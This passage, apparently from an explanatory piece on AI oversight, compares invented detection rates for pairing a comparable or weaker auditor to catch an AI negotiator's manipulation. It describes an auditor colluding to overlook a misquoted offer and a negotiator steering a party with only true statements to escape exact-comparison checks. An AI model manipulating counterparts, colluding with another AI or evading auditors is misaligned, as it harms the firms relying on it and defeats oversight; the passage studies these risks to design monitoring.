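| A comparable auditor and a weaker one making exact comparisons | 95 | 95 | 50% |

These invented rates illustrate why a second auditor's usefulness depends on more than its capability. A weaker auditor that judges freely helps catch slightly more manipulation than a second comparable auditor does, because its errors are independent, but it nearly triples the number of honest negotiations flagged. Limiting it to exact comparisons avoids that increase and misses only one of the extra manipulation cases.

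Exact comparisons would also make the arrangement harder to corrupt. If the comparable auditor agreed to overlook a misquoted offer, the weaker one could still find the mismatch. But if the negotiator steered A using only true statements, the firms would again depend on the comparable auditor to notice the steering and report it.
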